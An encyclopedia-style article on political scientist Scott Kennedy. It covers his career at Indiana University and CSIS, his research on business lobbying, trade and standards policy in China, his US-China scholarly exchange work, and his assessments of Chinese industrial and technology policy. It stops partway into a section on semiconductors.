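# Scott Kennedy: career and work on China's political economy

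## Who is Scott Kennedy, and what posts has he held?

Scott Kennedy is an American political scientist who studies China's political economy, or how politics and economic interests shape each other there. He works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan, nonprofit think tank in Washington, where he is a senior adviser and holds the Trustee Chair in Chinese Business and Economics. He previously taught at Indiana University. Much of his work concerns industrial policy, which is government action to build up chosen industries through measures such as subsidies, procurement or protection. He also advises on the American response to China's technology drive. That response includes export controls, which ban or require licenses for the sale of certain goods and technologies abroad, in this case mainly advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

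Journalists and legislators consult Kennedy because he knows both Chinese companies and the officials who regulate them. When Chinese leader Xi Jinping came to Washington in September 2026, NPR, Reuters, The Washington Post and CNBC all cited Kennedy within ten days, according to his CSIS biography. He is also active in track-2 dialogue, the unofficial talks that scholars, former officials and business people from two countries hold alongside formal diplomacy.

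### Education and first research

Kennedy's interest in Chinese began with his maternal grandfather, Bruno Weinschel. Kennedy (2026) tells the story in *The Power of Innovation*, a CSIS report on Chinese technology. Weinschel fled Nazi Germany, reached the United States in 1939 and became a microwave engineer with his own firm in Maryland. He was president of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in 1986, and after a trip to India and China for the institute, he told Kennedy to study Chinese. Weinschel admired Singapore's development under Lee Kuan Yew and expected China to follow a similar path.

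The IEEE also develops technical standards, the agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together. Kennedy knew little about that side of his grandfather's life at the time, but standards later became one of his own research subjects.

Kennedy earned a BA in foreign affairs from the University of Virginia in 1989. As an undergraduate, he spent the spring of 1988 at Beijing Foreign Languages Normal College, according to his February 2016 curriculum vitae. That date is consistent with CSIS's statement in 2026 that he had been traveling to China for 38 years. He then did a year of language study in Taipei, where he also taught English. In 1990 he entered the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington. He spent the 1991–92 academic year at the Hopkins-Nanjing Center, where professors from Nanjing University taught him Chinese politics,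 economics and history in Mandarin, and completed his MA in December 1992.

Kennedy's first jobs were in research support. He translated Chinese articles for half a year for the Cold War International History Project at the Woodrow Wilson Center. From February 1993 to August 1997 he was a research assistant at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, where he gathered and translated material for senior scholars, including Nicholas Lardy, who was studying China's economic reforms. In 1996 he and Lardy published a newspaper article, "China's No Renegade Mercantilist Trader", an early sign of Kennedy's position in the American debate over Chinese trade.

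Kennedy began his doctorate at George Washington University in 1995, while still at Brookings. He returned to China for a year to research his dissertation. He worked from Peking University's Research Center for Contemporary China from August 1998 to May 1999, then from the Pudong Institute for the US Economy in Shanghai for three months, and also did research in Guangdong. During the academic year he taught a course for foreign students at Capital Normal University in Beijing on how to observe people and situations in urban China. A Brookings fellowship paid for the writing. The university awarded him the PhD in January 2002, and his department nominated the dissertation for the American Political Science Association's prize in comparative politics.

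### Indiana University

Kennedy started teaching at Indiana University in Bloomington as a lecturer in August 2000, and became an assistant professor in March 2002 and an associate professor in July 2006. He held a joint appointment in political science and in East Asian languages and cultures, and from 2012 he was also an adjunct professor in the business school. Harvard University Press published his book *The Business of Lobbying in China* in 2005, and a Fulbright award supported his research in 2008–09.

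In February 2007 he became founding director of the university's Research Center for Chinese Politics and Business, and he held the post until December 2014. The center worked on questions involving both Chinese politics and international business, and ran a year-round office in Beijing, first at the University of International Business and Economics and later in the Tsinghua Science Park. During Kennedy's tenure it hosted more than 40 colloquia, a dozen conferences and more than ten roundtables, and issued 36 working papers, one book and a major policy report. These figures come from the center's own news release, published by Inside Indiana Business as *Man to Lead IU Chinese Politics and Business Center* (2014), and don't show how much anyone in government or business used the results.

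In October 2011, ten years after China joined the World Trade Organization, the center held a conference in Beijing on what the country had learned from membership. Kennedy contributed papers on the effects of antidumping verdicts and on China's long campaign to be recognized as a market economy. In 2013, Kennedy and He Fan published a report on global governance with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and presented it in New York, Washington and Beijing within ten days. A later project used a survey of 700 Chinese and foreign companies to examine whether politics, business interest or altruism drives corporate giving in China.

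Indiana University paid to establish the center, which then raised almost $800,000 from outside. In his CV Kennedy lists three foundation grants from those years:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Luce Foundation | $250,000 | Global governance | 2010–13 |
| Henry Luce Foundation | $300,000 | Philanthropy in China | 2013–16 |
| Ford Foundation | $109,000 | Corporate governance | 2013–16 |

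These add up to $659,000, just over four-fifths of the total. Neither the CV nor the news release identifies the donors of the remainder. The two also describe the Ford money differently. According to the release, Ford supported the philanthropy initiative together with Luce. The center, which studied relations between business and government, had a 12-member advisory board from both industry and academia.

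Kennedy also wrote for readers outside academia in this period. He wrote the China Policy Watch series for GaveKal Dragonomics, a research firm with clients in business and finance, according to the Wilson Center's *Scott Kennedy*. He had therefore done similar work before he wrote short policy analyses at CSIS.

Joyce Man, an economist at Indiana University, succeeded Kennedy as director on 1 January 2015. She also took over as academic director of the university's China Office in Beijing, a post he had been the first to hold.

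### The move to CSIS

Kennedy joined CSIS in January 2015 as deputy director of the Freeman Chair in China Studies, its program on Chinese politics and policymaking. He also directed a new Project on Chinese Business and Political Economy. CSIS's *Freeman Chair in China Studies* dates the announcement of his appointment to 26 January. On 28 January, he testified on the climate for foreign investment in China before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on U.S.-China relations. He had also appeared before the commission in 2007.

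Kennedy left Bloomington on a leave of absence, and his February 2016 CV still listed his Indiana associate professorship as a current position, "on leave". Later biographies, including the one in *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling* (Kennedy 2024), date his time as a professor there from 2000 to 2014. He most likely stopped working at Indiana at the end of 2014 but kept the appointment for at least another 13 months. These biographies do not say when he formally gave it up.

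There is also no exact date for his appointment as Trustee Chair. A biography that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published for a later hearing lists a book from August 2017 and still lists him as senior adviser of the Freeman Chair. CSIS was billing him as Trustee Chair at its events by February 2022, so the appointment came sometime between the two.

A chair of this kind is more like a small research department than a professorship. Its subjects include China's macroeconomy, supply chains, clean technology, and the behavior of individual companies. Four research staff and ten interns worked on *The Power of Innovation* over the years, and the Smith Richardson Foundation provided most of the funding. CSIS takes no policy positions, so the recommendations in such reports are Kennedy's alone.

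### Fieldwork and interviews

Kennedy likes to joke that his primary research method is "jet lag". He travels to China often, tours factories and talks to entrepreneurs and engineers. He says some plants hugely impress him and others disappoint him. In July 2025, he visited the Shenzhen headquarters of the electric-vehicle maker BYD, where his hosts showed him an off-road vehicle that launches a drone from its roof while moving. According to the USCC's biography of him, he has interviewed "thousands" of officials, executives, lawyers, nonprofit organizations and scholars.

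Kennedy's method depends more on meeting the same people repeatedly than on the total number of meetings. At a public event transcribed in CSIS's *A Washingtonian in Beijing* (2022), he said that people in China are guarded at a first meeting, more guarded in a group of strangers, and most guarded online, where anybody might be watching. He said it helps a great deal to have met some of them ten or twenty times. At one meeting he attended that year, a participant opened every sentence with the words "Xi Jinping says", and Kennedy found even this useful to see. He also said that Chinese contacts don't necessarily agree with an American in private. He heard people blame the United States entirely for the decline in relations, and he heard real disagreement over China's policy toward Russia and over whether the country could overcome technology restrictions.

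For *The Power of Innovation*, Kennedy interviewed executives, technologists, industry association representatives, officials and participants in international organizations, in China, the United States and elsewhere. He granted all of them anonymity because the subjects were sensitive and he wanted frank answers. These are good reasons, and many researchers on China do the same. But while readers can look up the policy documents and statistics behind an argument and dispute how Kennedy uses them, they cannot go back to an unnamed executive, judge whether a remark was typical, or find out who declined to talk. Relying on long-standing contacts may also introduce bias, since people who repeatedly agree to meet an American researcher are probably not representative of Chinese business. Claims based on trade figures or published plans therefore deserve more confidence than claims about what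 Chinese insiders privately think, at least until someone with different contacts reports the same thing.

### Keeping scholarly contact alive

Kennedy's research depends on travel, which made it hard to do when the pandemic closed China's borders. In late 2021, he and Wang Jisi, founding president of Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, planned to visit each other's countries to show that in-person research still mattered. Wang spent five weeks in Washington, New York and Boston in early 2022, and Kennedy went to China that autumn. CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange* describes him as "the first member of the Washington policy community to visit China since the pandemic".

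He arrived on the mainland on 7 September and left on 17 October. After a shorter period in Taiwan, he spent ten days in quarantine in Beijing, then three weeks in Beijing and one in Shanghai. *US expert on China aims to ‘crack open’ echo chambers, renew relations*, by Amber Wang in the South China Morning Post, reports that he met a vice foreign minister, among others. Friends had warned him that political tension would keep people from meeting him, but few refused. He found people in Shanghai still traumatized by a lockdown of two to three months. His contacts in Beijing were only guessing about the coming Communist Party congress, though on earlier trips they would have had some information or at least very good rumors.

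One Chinese friend of several decades thought such journeys unnecessary, telling Kennedy that everything worth knowing about the United States was online and that the State Department would only read out its talking points. Kennedy replied that he travels to be surprised, including by things he could not have known to ask about. Before going, he had not known that Beijing had cleaned up its air and rivers, or that so many companies were bringing out electric vehicles. This is a fair defense of field research on business and society, but it would be weaker for other disciplines. Kennedy conceded that a historian hoping to use Chinese archives would have had a far harder time.

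In *Breaking the Ice*, published in April 2023, Kennedy and Wang argue that relations were deteriorating before the pandemic, but that the loss of contact worsened the decline by creating an echo chamber in each capital. They describe direct communication as necessary but not sufficient for stability, and offer five proposals for breaking the cycle. At the launch, Kennedy gave priority to restoring connections, particularly flights, according to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. The diagnosis is plausible, but their two visits are not enough evidence to separate the effect of lost contact from that of the disputes over trade, technology and security that were already souring relations.

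CSIS and Peking University then expanded the experiment. Twelve American scholars met 17 Chinese colleagues in Beijing in July 2023, and a second conference was in Washington in October. The Luce Foundation funded the project, and the China-United States Exchange Foundation gave Peking University money for the Chinese participants. The resulting volume, *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling*, appeared in March 2024 with 27 essays on fields from economics and history to climate policy and AI governance.

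The contributors agreed that both governments had "over-securitized" scholarship, meaning that they had restricted it out of a heightened fear of national security threats. The effects included visa denials, the risk of interrogation or detention, tighter rules on research data and less room to publish independent views. The contributors disagreed about the current value of exchange. Some thought it was limited for the time being and worried that the wish to keep access was encouraging self-censorship. Others thought exchange had large benefits under the same conditions. These differences did not follow nationality or discipline.

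In the closing chapter, Kennedy argues that de-risking, the usual approach to security risk, guards against only one kind of mistake. De-risking means reducing ties where they create dependence or danger, without cutting them altogether. Governments try to avoid "errors of commission", where an exchange weakens national security, but they overlook "errors of omission", where they block an exchange that would have strengthened it, for example by advancing basic science or correcting a misreading of the other side's intentions. Kennedy's alternative, "calibrated coupling", starts from the value of the connection and then adjusts the terms to the risk. Two years later he applied the phrase to technology ties as well.

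Kennedy recommends that the United States stop categorical visa denials in science and engineering, revive the Fulbright program with China that it suspended in 2020, and renew the science and technology agreement that the two countries first signed in 1979. He says China should address the fear of detention and exit bans, and the legal uncertainty over collecting data. He also recommends that universities publish their agreements with Chinese partners.

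The main weakness of the case is that the people making it depend on exchange for their own work. Kennedy writes that any single meeting may achieve little but that the value of such contacts "increases exponentially over time", a claim he bases on long experience rather than measurement. But the volume includes several participants' doubts at length, which pure advocacy would be unlikely to do.

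Kennedy has since kept up several smaller channels. Big Data China, which the Trustee Chair runs with the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, selects new academic research on China and explains its policy implications. Its aim, according to CSIS's *Big Data China*, is to narrow the gap between academia and Washington. On his podcast, China Field Notes, Kennedy interviews people who live and work in China. Guests have included Chen Dongxiao, president of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, and, in Kennedy's *Building a Path Forward*, Yu Tiejun, Wang's successor at the Peking University institute. Heads of research institutes are well informed, but they are practiced at speaking in public, and a recorded conversation lacks the privacy that his other interviews rely on.

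He also co-organizes the U.S.-China Global Economic Order Dialogue, a track-2 forum. In November 2024 he published the CSIS paper "Managing U.S.-China Tensions over the Global Economic Order: Tentative Proposals" (title as listed in the 21st Century China Center's *Scott Kennedy*). Kennedy cites one count of more than 40 track-2 dialogues under way between the two countries in early 2024.

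## What did his academic research find about business and policy in China?

Most of Kennedy's academic research deals with business lobbying, meaning efforts by companies or their associations to influence public policy. In *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), he describes companies struggling against the government and one another over policy. They press for particular outcomes, offer officials alternatives and often set the agenda, even though the Communist Party faces no competitive elections, has a say in who runs state-owned companies and tightly controls independent organizations.

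Kennedy traces this to the market reforms. As central planning receded, the state passed thousands of laws and regulations on starting a company, raising capital, hiring, selling and paying tax. Companies now cared about profit, so they had good reason to care about these rules. The Chinese press publicized the finished policies but said little about the disputes behind them, so Kennedy relied on more than 300 interviews for the book.

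Kennedy described the policy process most plainly in *The Extent of the Government's Control of China's Economy* (2007), his first testimony to the commission that advises Congress on relations with China. Top leaders can veto any major economic policy, but they usually leave daily decisions to the ministries and the legislature. These bodies have conflicting interests and bargain at length before adopting anything, which gives companies many chances to intervene. Kennedy therefore rejected the phrase "China, Inc.", which Americans had adapted from an older belief that Japan's government and industry acted as one.

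### Four models and three industries

Political scientists had four standard models for relations between a state and organized interests. Under pluralism, many independent groups compete for influence. Under corporatism, the state licenses one association for each industry, gives it a monopoly on representation and expects cooperation in return. Under clientelism, officials use personal ties to trade favors to particular companies for support or money. Under monism, the ruling party controls the organizations and uses them mostly to pass down orders.

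China's rules on industry associations are corporatist on paper. An association must register, answer to a supervising agency and, in principle, be the only one in its industry. In practice, Kennedy found, most Chinese companies lobbied alone or in informal groups. Foreign industry associations could not register at all, but officials tolerated some that operated openly. Kennedy concluded that none of the four models fits the whole country, because relations between business and government differ by industry. He writes in the book that "countries do not just have one political economy, but multiple political economies".

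Kennedy compared China's steel, consumer electronics and software industries. All three operate under the same political system, so he attributes the differences between them to economic factors. He argues that ownership, company size, concentration and technological sophistication all affect how an industry lobbies and what it gets.

Kennedy subtitled his chapter on the steel industry "Walking on One Leg". The main steel companies were large and state-owned, and such companies have little need of an association because they can take their case straight to the ministries. The pattern was less clear in consumer electronics, and he called that chapter "Sending Mixed Signals". Software had many smaller private companies and a strong foreign presence, and he described it as "Approaching Pluralism". These differences fit his later testimony that influential associations were exceptions, found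 mainly where small private companies dominated.

The policies included taxes, technical standards and intellectual property rights. China's intellectual property laws served software companies better than its enforcement did. Kennedy cites the political scientist Andrew Mertha, who found that foreign pressure was the main reason China reformed these laws. But few Chinese companies depended on intellectual property rights, so enforcement had little domestic support. An industry group, the Business Software Alliance, reported that software piracy fell only from 92% to 82% in three years.

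Government plans for associations did not always work. In a 2003 article on pricing policy, Kennedy examined how the state tried to use associations to organize the market economy. When he republished it in 2008, he added the word "failed" to the title.

The comparison is good evidence that industries differ, but weaker evidence of why they differ. Steel and software differ in ownership, size and technology, and three industries are too few to separate the effects of these factors. The comparison also cannot show how much the political system matters, because it is the same for all three industries.

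Victor Shih (2006), reviewing the book for the American Political Science Association, called it a "fascinating monograph" and thought Kennedy was astute to see that no single model could describe such a complex and fast-changing economy. Another reviewer, quoted by the publisher, wrote that the corporatist model was "increasingly inadequate" and that China "no longer fits the authoritarian model of popular imagination". The claim about authoritarianism goes too far, because companies that argue with a ministry over tariffs or taxes are not challenging the party's hold on power. Kennedy himself told the commission in 2007 that the formal political system had not changed.

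Kennedy next compared lobbying by large companies and industry associations, working with the Chinese scholar Deng Guosheng. Their article "Big Business and Industry Association Lobbying in China: The Paradox of Contrasting Styles" appeared in the China Journal in 2010. The subtitle refers to the different ways companies and associations lobby the same government. This difference is another problem for the corporatist model, in which a licensed association speaks for all its members, including large companies. In 2012, Kennedy and Deng published another article, in Chinese, on industry associations' lobbying and the factors behind it.

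### A trade case from start to finish

Kennedy extended the argument to trade in a 2005 article, "China's Porous Protectionism". China had cut tariffs, quotas and other traditional barriers to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and then began using the newer forms of protection that WTO rules allow. One of these is the antidumping duty, a tariff on goods that foreign companies sell below their normal price. The gap between the normal price and the sale price is called the dumping margin.

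In 1999, three Chinese steelmakers brought an antidumping case against stainless steel producers in Japan and South Korea. China was the world's largest steel producer but imported a lot of high-quality stainless steel that its own companies could not make. The applicants wanted to keep foreign producers out while they learned to make it. One of them had just merged into Baoshan Iron & Steel, the country's most advanced and politically influential steelmaker. Baoshan and the applicants lobbied hard behind the scenes, and at first they won. Several Japanese companies had to pay duties, and another Japanese company and six South Korean ones agreed to raise their prices by the dumping margin.

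The foreign producers then persuaded their Chinese customers, including famous makers of cars and home appliances, to submit briefs. The customers argued that domestic steelmakers did not produce quite the same goods, and that they needed the imports to make products for export. These companies had direct access to senior trade officials and could also get local governments to support them. The trade authorities compromised. They left the ruling in place but exempted many of the goods from penalties and let everything that went to China's duty-free zones enter without any tariff, so most of the steel was still imported.

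Kennedy uses the term "transnational political alliance" for cases like this, in which Chinese and foreign companies coordinate their positions or lobby in parallel for the same result. A similar case arose in 2002, when the United States put emergency duties on imported steel. China responded with quotas and duties on the grounds that steel shut out of America would flood its market. Chinese carmakers, appliance makers and oil companies complained about shortages and rising costs. At a public hearing that September, lawyers for the oil drilling industry said their clients had to import equipment because domestic machinery had led to the deaths of several workers. The government sharply cut the list of affected products and later suspended the measures.

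From 1997 to 2005, China opened antidumping investigations into 42 products, and the foreign side won a full or partial victory in just over 48% of the concluded cases. American companies avoided significant penalties in at least 7 of 19 cases, or about 37%. Kennedy found these numbers surprisingly high, given that the Chinese government was deciding the cases, and noted that China's average duties were lower than those of the United States and the European Union. But the 48% figure includes partial victories such as the stainless steel case, in which several companies still had to pay duties. Kennedy also conceded that some of the charges may have been frivolous.

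Based on this record, Kennedy told the commission that Congress should not pass across-the-board tariffs on Chinese goods, because case-by-case pressure, WTO complaints and lobbying by foreign companies and their Chinese partners were already defeating many protectionist efforts. He advised Congress to invest in education, research and infrastructure at home instead.

### WAPI and the standards wars

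Technical standards were a harder test, because the government had a strategy for them. Chinese manufacturers mostly assembled products that others had designed, and owed royalties to the foreign companies whose patents were built into the standards. Chinese standards would reduce those payments and might let Chinese companies collect royalties of their own. By 2007 China had developed its own standards for dozens of technologies, including video players, digital television and mobile phones.

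The best-known failure was WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless networks. China announced in 2003 that it would make WAPI mandatory as an alternative to Wi-Fi, as Kennedy and Suttmeier (2008) recount in *Standards, Stakeholders, and Innovation*. The foreign companies behind Wi-Fi and the US government objected loudly. Major Chinese technology companies, which had built Wi-Fi into their plans, told officials more quietly that they were unenthusiastic. In April 2004 Vice Premier Wu Yi announced that China would suspend the requirement. Three years later, Kennedy testified, Wi-Fi was still the only such standard in use in the country.

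In *The Political Economy of Standards Coalitions* (2006), Kennedy compares WAPI with IGRS, a Chinese standard for connecting televisions, computers, phones and printers in the home. Lenovo, TCL, Konka, Hisense and Great Wall had formed the alliance behind IGRS. According to Salon's summary of his explanation in *Home networking, the Chinese way* (2006), WAPI had political backing but very little industry support, while IGRS came from the companies themselves, with some government help, and was open to foreign partners. Kennedy expected more contests like the one over IGRS, and expected foreign companies to lose some of them because they were "in the wrong coalition", rather than because of outright protectionism.

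Kennedy's explanation of WAPI's failure is convincing, but his comparison requires IGRS to be a success, and it was not yet one. In 2006 IGRS was "gaining traction" but faced a rival standard backed by Sony, Microsoft, Intel and Nokia. A year later Kennedy said that China had not achieved any substantial success with its own standards, including in home networking. Ping Gao's case history *WAPI* presents the episode as a dispute between industrial coalitions in China and the United States, which makes it more of a conflict between the two countries than it is in Kennedy's account. Washington and the Chinese companies were pressing for the same result at the same time, so the outcome alone cannot show which of them mattered more.

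Kennedy also studied "indigenous innovation", the policy of promoting technology that Chinese companies develop and own. In late 2009 Chinese agencies announced plans to favor such products in government purchasing, and foreign companies protested. Kennedy's 2010 article in the China Economic Quarterly was titled "Indigenous Innovation: Not as Scary as It Sounds". In a 2011 conference paper, he analyzed the policy in terms of interest groups, much as he had analyzed trade and standards. President Hu Jintao promised in Washington in January 2011 that China would not link innovation policy to procurement preferences, and by March 2012 Kennedy had asked in print whether this was a "techno-nationalist retreat".

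These arguments all depend on how closely Chinese industry was tied to foreign business at the time. In 2007, companies with foreign investment produced about 60% of China's exports and more than 85% of its information technology exports. Kennedy thought that because of these ties, some in China would keep opposing protection even as Chinese companies became more capable. But a company that owns its technology and sells mainly at home has less reason to defend foreign suppliers, and China has since gained real influence over some standards, notably 5G. So his confident conclusions about these early failures don't carry over to later periods. The same is true of a 2013 conference paper in which he and Gauss Chu set out to explain "failure" in China's rare earths sector, since controls on rare earth exports gave Beijing some of its strongest leverage over the United States in 2025.

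### The Beijing Consensus

It is hard to see how China could offer the world a single model if it has several political economies. Kennedy took up this question in *The Myth of the Beijing Consensus* (2010). The older term, Washington Consensus, refers to policies that economists and institutions in Washington recommended to developing countries from the late 1980s, including budget discipline, free trade and privatization. In 2004 the writer Joshua Cooper Ramo proposed that China had found an alternative, which he called the Beijing Consensus. It emphasized innovation, sustainable and fair growth, and national independence.

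Kennedy argues that the Beijing Consensus is a poor description of what China did. It gets the facts of the reforms wrong and ignores both the similarities and the differences between China and other countries. His own research gives reason to doubt its claim about innovation, since much of China's high-technology trade came from foreign companies and many of China's own standards had failed. He was not defending the Washington Consensus, and he says explicitly that his criticism does not rest on its merits.

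*Whose China Model is it Anyway?* (2012), by Matt Ferchen, argues that any attempt to contrast the Chinese and American models of state and economy is inherently political and open to criticism from several directions. On this view, Kennedy's correction of the record is itself a position in a political argument. *What consensus?* (2015), an article in International Affairs, argues that the financial crisis, which began in the United States, damaged the appeal of American capitalism and made alternatives such as the Beijing Consensus more prominent. It links this partly to a long-term shift in the relative positions of the two countries. Neither argument makes Ramo's account of the reforms accurate, but they explain why the idea could survive an effective factual criticism. Governments that dislike Washington's advice can find a Chinese alternative useful whether or not China followed it.

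Kennedy responded by editing *Beyond the Middle Kingdom* (2011), in which eight authors compare China with France, Russia, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa. Most research on China had looked at China alone, partly because the country is so demanding to study and partly because scholars considered it unique. Kennedy's own chapter compares business lobbying in China with lobbying elsewhere, which partly fills the gap left by the three-industry study. Marc Szepan, reviewing the collection in the China Journal, agreed that "overly simplified references to a single development model" could not explain China's transformation.

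Kennedy also studied China's conduct in international economic bodies. He and Shuaihua Cheng edited *From Rule Takers to Rule Makers* (2012), which the Indiana center published with a trade institute in Geneva. In his own chapter, he asks what kind of "status quo power" China is. He had earlier called China's challenge to global economic governance "modest". A later book, *The Dragon's Learning Curve*, continued this research.

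### Lobbying under Xi Jinping

Kennedy did his main research on lobbying before Xi took power in 2012, and one of its premises has since become doubtful. In 2007 he said that the top leaders typically stayed out of day-to-day economic policy. Xi has since drawn far more authority into party bodies that he leads, so companies have fewer rival agencies with decision-making power to seek as allies. In 2015 Kennedy and Christopher Johnson were already describing the "blurred lines of party and government" in Foreign Affairs.

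Companies have continued to lobby nonetheless. In *Environmental Clientelism* (2023), Jun Li and Jing Vivian Zhan study private companies caught up in Xi's environmental crackdowns, which shut down many businesses. Some of the companies lobbied officials directly and others worked through business associations, the same two channels that Kennedy described. But they were trying to survive the enforcement of existing rules, while Kennedy's steelmakers and electronics companies were trying to shape national rules. The word "clientelism" in the title suggests that personal ties to officials matter more here than open competition between interests.

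Hua Wang (2023), in the Review of Policy Research, more directly challenges earlier studies of lobbying in China, most of which looked at big business and national policy. Some of them held that differences in political institutions do not affect lobbying. The criticism applies to Kennedy's choice of cases, which were all national industries that had the attention of senior officials, and to his emphasis on economic causes. Small companies dealing with a county government may lobby quite differently.

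*How lobbies works in China*, an account in Pearls and Irritations, reports the view that the Chinese government balances political, economic and social goals, and that its interests are closest to those of companies when economic goals come first. The rules on private tutoring and video games in recent years came from social goals, which left the companies with much less to offer in their own defense. The alliances Kennedy studied worked by showing officials that protection would hurt exports or raise costs. That argument probably still works on a tariff or a technical rule, but it is of little use to a company whose whole business the leadership has decided to cut back.

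## How has he judged China's progress in technology?

At CSIS, Kennedy shifted from studying how companies influence Chinese policy to studying the policy's effects. Since 2017 he has become steadily more impressed by China's technology, but he still expects results to vary widely across industries.

### The fat dragon

Kennedy (2017), in *The Fat Tech Dragon*, asked whether China's technology policy was working. Many American complaints about the policy that year were about fairness, and his Chinese counterparts often replied that other governments had done the same. To assess the policy's results, Kennedy compared inputs, mainly funding for research and development (R&D), with two kinds of output: intellectual property and commercial performance. He mostly used national figures that allowed comparison over time and between countries, and supplemented them with interviews.

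Kennedy argued that China was spending unprecedented sums on technology and getting too little back. It had a great many patents, but they were driven more by bureaucratic targets than by market demand and earned little in licensing. Funders avoided basic research, so companies made their money less from new technology than from new applications and business models. Kennedy called the conversion of inputs into technology "metabolism", and described China as a fat dragon because its metabolism was low. He summed up the results as "good-enough innovation". Much of the money might be going to waste, but strong manufacturing, accumulated know-how and a huge market were still bringing gradual progress.

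Kennedy warned that China, even if it innovated inefficiently, could do to semiconductors, artificial intelligence and pharmaceuticals what it had done to steel and aluminum, with state-backed companies taking market share until foreign rivals could no longer afford to invest in R&D. Sponsors of the research included Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which all had an interest in that warning. His later work contradicts the warning about pharmaceuticals.

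### Electric vehicles and the cost of industrial policy

Kennedy's change of mind is clearest on electric vehicles, as the titles in CSIS's list of his publications show. In November 2018 he published the report *China's Risky Drive into New-Energy Vehicles* and, with Mingda Qiu, a commentary that called the policy an "expensive gamble". Two years later he published *The Coming NEV War?*, and by June 2024 he was calling the industry "subsidized yet striking".

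The early caution was reasonable. By his later count, state support equaled 42.4% of the value of all electric vehicles sold in China from 2009 to 2017. But that share fell to 11.4% in 2023, when annual sales reached almost $396 billion.

In February 2020 Kennedy edited *China's Uneven High-Tech Drive*, and he has broadly held since then that China's progress in technology is uneven. In December 2020 he called COMAC, China's state-owned airliner manufacturer, an "aerospace minor leaguer".

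He then estimated what this support cost. *Red Ink* (2022), which he wrote with Gerard DiPippo and Ilaria Mazzocco, adds up China's direct subsidies, tax breaks, support for R&D, below-market credit, state investment funds and special help for state-owned companies. The total for 2019 was almost $250 billion, or 1.73% of GDP. The United States spent the second-largest amount, almost $84 billion, or 0.39% of its GDP. South Korea had the second-highest share of GDP, at 0.67%.

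The Chinese figure rises to about 4.9% of GDP with slightly looser assumptions and more items, such as government procurement. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how industrial policy is defined, and the comparison between countries uses the narrow definition. Kennedy reports that the International Monetary Fund in 2025 put Chinese spending at 4.0% to 5.5% of GDP for 2011–23, more than three times what the European Union spent. That supports the higher estimate, though the IMF used a similar method and so might have made the same errors.

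### Four kinds of outcome

*The Power of Innovation* (March 2026) is Kennedy's fullest assessment. The inputs he measured in 2017 have kept growing. His April follow-up, *China's High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts*, puts China's R&D spending in 2024 at $1.03 trillion, against $1.01 trillion in the United States, after adjusting for price differences between the two countries. In 2023, the year used in the March report, China was still just behind. The government funds a larger share of R&D in China than in the United States, where companies fund a larger share.

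China's outputs have also improved. It rose from 43rd in the Global Innovation Index in 2010 to 10th in 2025, and it ranks first for knowledge and technology outputs but only 44th for institutions. Its royalties from abroad, a good test of whether its patents are valuable, grew from $1.1 billion in 2015 to $10.1 billion in 2024. That is real progress since *The Fat Tech Dragon*, but American institutions received $169.5 billion in 2024, and China paid out $45.8 billion.

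Industries differ widely within these national figures, so Kennedy sorts them by two questions. The first is whether Chinese companies succeed, judged by measures such as innovation, exports and market share. The second is how China's activity affects the industry worldwide. He calls the effect "conforming" if the global industry stays largely intact, and "disruptive" if subsidies or new technology upset its costs, supply chains or business models.

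| Category | Main case | Other industries Kennedy puts there |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming success | Pharmaceuticals | Medical equipment, social media, online shopping, mobile phones |
| Disruptive success | Electric vehicles | Wind and solar power, telecommunications equipment, steel and aluminum |
| Conforming failure | Commercial aircraft | Education, healthcare, advanced machine tools |
| Disruptive failure | Advanced semiconductors | None |

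Kennedy's detailed example of a conforming success is pharmaceuticals, which he chose because the industry seemed so unlikely to succeed. It had a history of scandals, weak patent protection and strict price controls. From 2015 regulators sped up approvals, punished fraudulent trial data and strengthened patent rights, and private companies moved into a business that state-owned ones had dominated. Scientists who had trained in the West and worked for Western drug companies founded most of the leading firms. China's share of the world's clinical trials rose from 25% in 2019 to 39% in 2023. In 2024 more than 1,250 novel drugs entered development there, compared with 1,440 in the United States. Kennedy calls the success conforming because Western drug companies treat these firms as partners that can run trials and develop drugs with them. The label may stop fitting if the Chinese firms start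 to take sales from their Western partners.

Kennedy classes electric vehicles as a disruptive success. China first relied on joint ventures between state-owned and foreign carmakers, which left the Chinese side dependent on its partners' technology and brands. Private companies such as BYD and Geely entered the market despite rules meant to keep them out. Wan Gang, a former Audi engineer who became minister of science and technology, saw electrification as a way to leapfrog foreign producers. The government then supported both supply and demand, which Kennedy estimates cost $231 billion through 2023, not counting local rebates, cheap land or cheap credit. Electric vehicles went from about 5% of passenger car sales in China in 2019 to about half in 2024. Foreign carmakers now face subsidized exports and a technology they had treated as a niche.

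Commercial aircraft are Kennedy's example of a conforming failure. COMAC delivered its first C919, a single-aisle jet meant to compete with the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320, in December 2022, years late. It delivered 15 in 2025 against a target of 75. The plane depends on foreign suppliers for 90% of its components and 72% of its avionics, according to a Rhodium Group analysis that Kennedy cites. Interviewees told him that Chinese airlines order the C919 but would rather fly only Boeing and Airbus planes.

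Kennedy gives several reasons for China's failure in commercial aircraft. Engine makers rely on knowledge their teams have built up over decades of testing. Manufacturers sell planes in the low thousands each year, so they have few chances to learn from mistakes, and a serious crash could end the project. COMAC is also a rigid state-owned company that hired several hundred foreign experts but gave them little authority and separated them from their Chinese colleagues. China still buys foreign planes and parts, so its failure does the global industry little harm.

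### Are advanced chips a failure?

Only advanced semiconductors fall in the disruptive-failure category, and this is the most debatable of the four verdicts. From the 1990s, China built up national champions and invited foreign manufacturers, with little result. It launched a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and spent about $142 billion on chips over the following decade.

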